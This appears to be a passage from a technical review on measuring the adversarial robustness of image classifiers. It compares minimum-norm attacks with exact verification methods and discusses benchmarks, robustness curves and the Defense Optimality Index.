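| σ-zero (2025) | L0 | Either | Smooth pixel count and an adjustable threshold |
| APGD_min (2026) | L1, L2, L∞ | Either | Auto-PGD with an adjustable budget |

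## How close attacks come to the true minimum

All of these attacks give only upper bounds on the true minimum. Ranking the attacks shows which bound is tightest, but not how far it is from the minimum. Bounding that distance also requires a proven lower bound. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of 0.042 and a proof rules out any successful perturbation below 0.038, the minimum lies between those two values.

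### Proving that nothing smaller works

Most exact proofs are for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which is off for negative inputs and on for positive ones. If we know which units are on, the network is linear, and standard software can find the smallest L1 or L∞ perturbation exactly. A verifier therefore works through the possible combinations of on and off units.

Suppose a one-pixel classifier has the score 0.2 − max(0, u − 0.4), where u is the pixel value, and its label is correct while the score is positive. For an image with u = 0.3, there are two cases:

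- If the unit is off, u is at most 0.4 and the score is 0.2, so the label can't change.
- If the unit is on, the score is 0.6 − u, which reaches zero at u = 0.6.

The smallest perturbation is therefore 0.3. A gradient attack that starts from the image never finds it, because the slope there is zero.

Each ReLU unit has two cases, so 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general solver may end up trying them all. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that puts off splitting the problem into cases. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), the solver gives every variable a value, even if some values are inconsistent with the network, and then fixes the inconsistent ReLUs one at a time. It may still have to split some units, and in the worst case the number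 of splits grows exponentially. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) reports, however, that many problems don't require splitting.

Reluplex checks whether any adversarial example exists within a distance d. A tester finds the minimum distance by binary search on d. In the one-pixel example, none exists within 0.2 but one exists within 0.35, so the minimum lies between those distances, and further checks narrow the range.

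Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each ReLU a switch variable a instead. If the unit's input z must lie between L and U, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·a, h ≤ z − L(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal z. The solver searches over these switches, but a unit that stays on or off throughout the allowed range doesn't need one. In the one-pixel example, a budget of 0.05 keeps z between −0.15 and −0.05, so the unit is always off. A budget of 0.2 lets z range from −0.3 to 0.1, so the unit can be on or off and needs a switch.

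The number of undecided units therefore affects the running time more than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues tested two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each on MNIST digits. One, trained to make proofs easier, left an average of 121 units undecided per digit, and verification took 3.5 seconds per digit. The other, trained adversarially, left 546 undecided, and verification took 136 seconds.

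The method was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding minimum L∞ perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, it ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. However, that network had been trained to make proofs easier, and it mislabelled 73% of unaltered images.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. A fast method for finding the true minimum on every network is therefore unlikely to exist. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks can still be easy to verify.

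Faster proofs give a looser lower bound. One faster method lets the switch a take any value between 0 and 1. In the example with L = −0.3 and U = 0.1, a unit with input −0.1 could then output 0.05, although its real output is 0. The proof has to account for these impossible outputs too, so it often fails even when the network is robust. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best such bound under L∞ was less than half the true minimum.

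### Measured gaps

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex to check how close the Carlini–Wagner attack comes to the true minimum distortion. The MNIST network had 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and labelled 97% of digits correctly. For each of ten digit images, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would make the network label it as each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 searches per network and norm. Each search started from the attack's result and stopped when the upper and lower bounds on the minimum were within 0.001. The averages below cover only the searches that finished.

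| Network and norm | Searches finished | Attack | Proven minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(The last column averages the percentage reductions of the individual searches, so it differs from the reduction in the average size.)

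In the finished searches, the attack was fairly close to the minimum on average, but those searches may not be typical. On the ordinary network under L∞, the attack's average perturbation was 0.042 for the 38 finished searches and 0.063 for all 90. The other 52 therefore averaged about 0.078, and their distance from the minimum is unknown. The L1 searches were slower because measuring L1 size adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

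In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. Random starting points didn't help much, but when Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the proven solution, gradient descent found it. Large gaps also clustered on particular images. For one handwritten 9, the proven perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's across the target labels.

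Gradient descent can fail on simpler models too. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) trained two support vector machines on the same two-feature data, and both classified every test point correctly. From the same two starting points, gradient descent reached the decision boundary of one model, but on the other it moved away from the boundary or took far more steps.

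Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, using about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine small networks per dataset. They took the smallest L∞ perturbation found by any of seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and compared it with the exact minimum from Tjeng and colleagues' solver. The smallest perturbation found exceeded the exact minimum by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the difference was less than one step on the 256-level pixel scale for 98% of images.

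These gaps are smaller than the 11.6% that Carlini and colleagues found, but Marro and Lombardi used several attacks and accepted any wrong label. They also left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases that the solver couldn't settle. Their networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and none labelled more than 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the result may not hold for the networks people use.

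The whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours, or 39 days on a 48-core machine. A faster version of the attack pool took about 8 hours on a desktop computer and was nearly as accurate. A straight line fitted to its attack distances explained 99% of the variation in the true distances, so a tester could correct for the usual overestimate on similar networks.

### Small errors in distance, many missed images

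An attack that finds nearly minimal perturbations can still miss many adversarial examples at a fixed budget. If its perturbations are always 12% larger than the true minimum, then at a budget of 0.3 it fails on every image whose true minimum is between 0.268 and 0.3.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how many errors PGD missed on MNIST. For the networks below, their solver determined whether each digit had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, so the true error rates are exact. The last column excludes digits that the network misclassified without any attack.

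| Training and L∞ budget | Error, unaltered | Error under PGD | True error | Share of vulnerable digits PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For proofs, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| For proofs, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| For proofs, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| For proofs, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

PGD was much more likely to miss a digit whose true minimum was close to the budget. PGD is older than the attacks in AutoAttack, so these figures don't show how many errors a current test would miss.

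### Testing with the attack used in training

The choice of attack matters even more when researchers have trained the network against a particular attack. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, warned that such a network may resist one search method but remain just as easy to fool with another.

They demonstrated this on LeNet, a small MNIST network, using L-BFGS and an attack of their own. Their attack searches only perturbations that leave every ReLU on or off as it is for the original image. The network is linear over these perturbations, so a linear program can find the smallest one, in L∞ norm, that produces the runner-up label. The result is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because a smaller perturbation that switches some units may exist.

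The researchers trained copies of the network on examples from each attack, then tested every copy with both attacks. The figures are the share of test digits for which each attack found an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 20 on the 256-level scale.

| Network | Measured with L-BFGS | Measured with the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
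| Trained on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

After the network was trained on L-BFGS examples, the L-BFGS attack found a quarter fewer errors, but the linear program found almost as many as before. The L-BFGS attack may have found so few errors under L∞ partly because Szegedy and colleagues had designed it for L2.

The same warning applies to the network that Bastani and colleagues trained. Its fall from 7.15% to 5.03% was measured with the same attack used to train it. With L-BFGS, which was not used in training, the improvement was smaller, from 1.32% to 1.12%.

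A proven minimum avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on any attack. Carlini and colleagues compared the ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 35 L∞ searches that finished for both. The average proven minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, or 4.2 times, so adversarial training had made the network harder to fool by any method on these digits. Measured by the attack alone, the gain was nearly the same, from 0.042 to 0.18. But in 7 of the 35 cases the proven minimum became smaller, by an average of 12.8%.

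### The best result of many attacks

Researchers cannot compute the exact minimum perturbation for most large networks, so their reference is the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large set has found. *AttackBench* scores each attack by how close it comes to this reference.

The calculation uses a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller. The area runs from zero to the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, written ε_min. The score is

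(clean accuracy × ε_min − area for this attack) / (clean accuracy × ε_min − area for the reference)

Suppose a network labels four images correctly, and two attacks find perturbations of these sizes:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Here ε_min is 0.4. Each area is the average distance, with distances above 0.4 counted as 0.4, which gives 0.275 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.225 for the reference. A scores 0.125/0.175, or 71%, and B scores 0.15/0.175, or 86%. If the attacks were ranked by success rate at a single budget, the ranking would depend on the budget. At 0.3, A succeeds on two images and B on three, but at 0.4, A succeeds on all four and B on three.

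The scores depend on which attacks are in the set. If a third attack finds a perturbation of 0.3 for image 4, ε_min falls to 0.3 and A and B both score 75%, although neither has changed. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the set found a smaller perturbation, but smaller ones may still exist.

Cinà and colleagues ran the 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They gave every attack the same limit on forward and backward passes and kept the best perturbation it found rather than the last. The four leading attacks, σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD, did consistently well on both datasets, though Auto-PGD was slower than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet.

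The software mattered as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues say these gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some implementations also could not handle a separate budget for each image.

### Robustness curves instead of one budget

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed testing defences in the same way, with a full curve of robust accuracy against ε instead of its value at one ε. They argued that two defences' curves can cross, so their ranking may depend on ε, and that AutoAttack's result doesn't show how close it is to the worst case.

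Running all seven minimum-norm attacks, the random restarts and the targeted runs described earlier would take too long, so they selected a smaller set from these, called an ensemble, for each norm. The selection counts each forward or backward pass as one query. It repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average score most per added query, and it records the ensemble when the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. A tester can start with the smallest ensemble and extend the same run later.

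The test covered 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Scionis and colleagues used 17 models to choose the ensembles and held out the other 13. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the choices were not specific to the first group.

The table shows how many held-out models the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on. The first two columns are based on scores for the whole curve, and the third on robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget.

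| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | AutoAttack's usual ε, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The L2 result is the most convincing. At the usual L2 budget, the 12,000-query ensemble lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack. Every extra error is a real adversarial example, so this result doesn't depend on how the curves are scored. The average advantage under L1 was 0.6 points. Under L∞, the norm that most of these defences were trained for, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points at the usual budget.

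The whole-curve comparison is less reliable. AutoAttack doesn't report distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Under L∞, the average scores on the held-out models were about 99.6% for the ensemble and 99.2% for AutoAttack, a gap small enough for interpolation errors to matter. The reference curve also comes from the same pool as the ensembles, which gives the ensembles an advantage on this measure.

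Neither AutoAttack nor the ensemble is clearly more efficient. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it succeeds, so it needed between 192 and 7,006 queries per image on the held-out models, but it gives a result at only one perturbation budget. The ensemble uses 12,000 queries and gives the whole curve across budgets.

### How rankings change

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences changed rank by at least five places, and under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten changed by at least two.

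Some of these changes in ranking are inevitable. At a budget of zero, the ranking depends only on accuracy on unaltered images, and at very large budgets every defence's accuracy is close to zero. Changes beyond the usual budget would be more worrying, but under L∞ Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of defences change places there.

The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) ranks defences without requiring a choice of budget. It compares each model with a hypothetical ideal model that combines every defence's strengths. For each image, the ideal model's minimum perturbation is the largest of those found across all the models. A model's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the ideal model's curve.

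The index can rank two networks in the opposite order from their accuracy at a single budget. Under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, a network trained for L∞ kept 70.3% accuracy at the usual budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. But the second network had a slightly higher DOI, 60.4% compared with 59.5%, because it did better at larger budgets.

The index also shows that a network's robustness under one norm may be a poor predictor of its robustness under another. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest DOI under L∞, 87.7%, scored 54.2% under L2 and 25.5% under L1. A network trained for L1 came first under that norm and third under L0 and L2, but 16th of 20 under L∞.

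Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that both the index and the reference curve depend on the chosen attacks and models. They have released their set of models so that others can compare new defences with the same reference. Some of the team also worked on AttackBench and on FMN and σ-zero, two of the attacks in the pool, so an independent test would be useful. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so a defence that masks gradients could score too well.

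They suggest that a tester can reject a new defence after 4,000 queries if its curve is already below an older defence's 12,000-query curve, since more queries can only lower the new curve. This is a sensible way to save time, but the older curve is also only an upper limit on the true minimum, so a better attack on the older defence could still reverse the comparison.

### The case for keeping a fixed budget

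A single budget makes sense if the tester already knows which changes an attacker may make. Bastani and colleagues set a threshold of 20 on the 256-level scale because they wanted perturbations too small to affect how a person labels the image. They argued that once a network resists every change below the threshold, any further robustness doesn't matter.

The DOI instead counts robustness at every budget up to the point where the ideal model fails on all images, and it can hide images that are easy to attack. Of the two classifiers tested on four images earlier, the one that loses half its labels at a budget of 0.03 would have a DOI of 88%, and the one that keeps them all would have 33%.

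Proofs are also easier at a fixed budget, because the verifier solves one yes-or-no problem per image instead of a series, and a small budget leaves fewer ReLUs undecided. AutoAttack also has the practical advantage of including Square Attack, which can find errors that the ensembles miss because of masked gradients.

Publishing the whole curve would let readers look up the result at any budget, including the usual one. The disagreement is mainly about how to rank defences whose curves cross, which requires deciding which budgets matter most. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to consider where on the curve robustness matters for their own use, which also means choosing a budget or a range of budgets.
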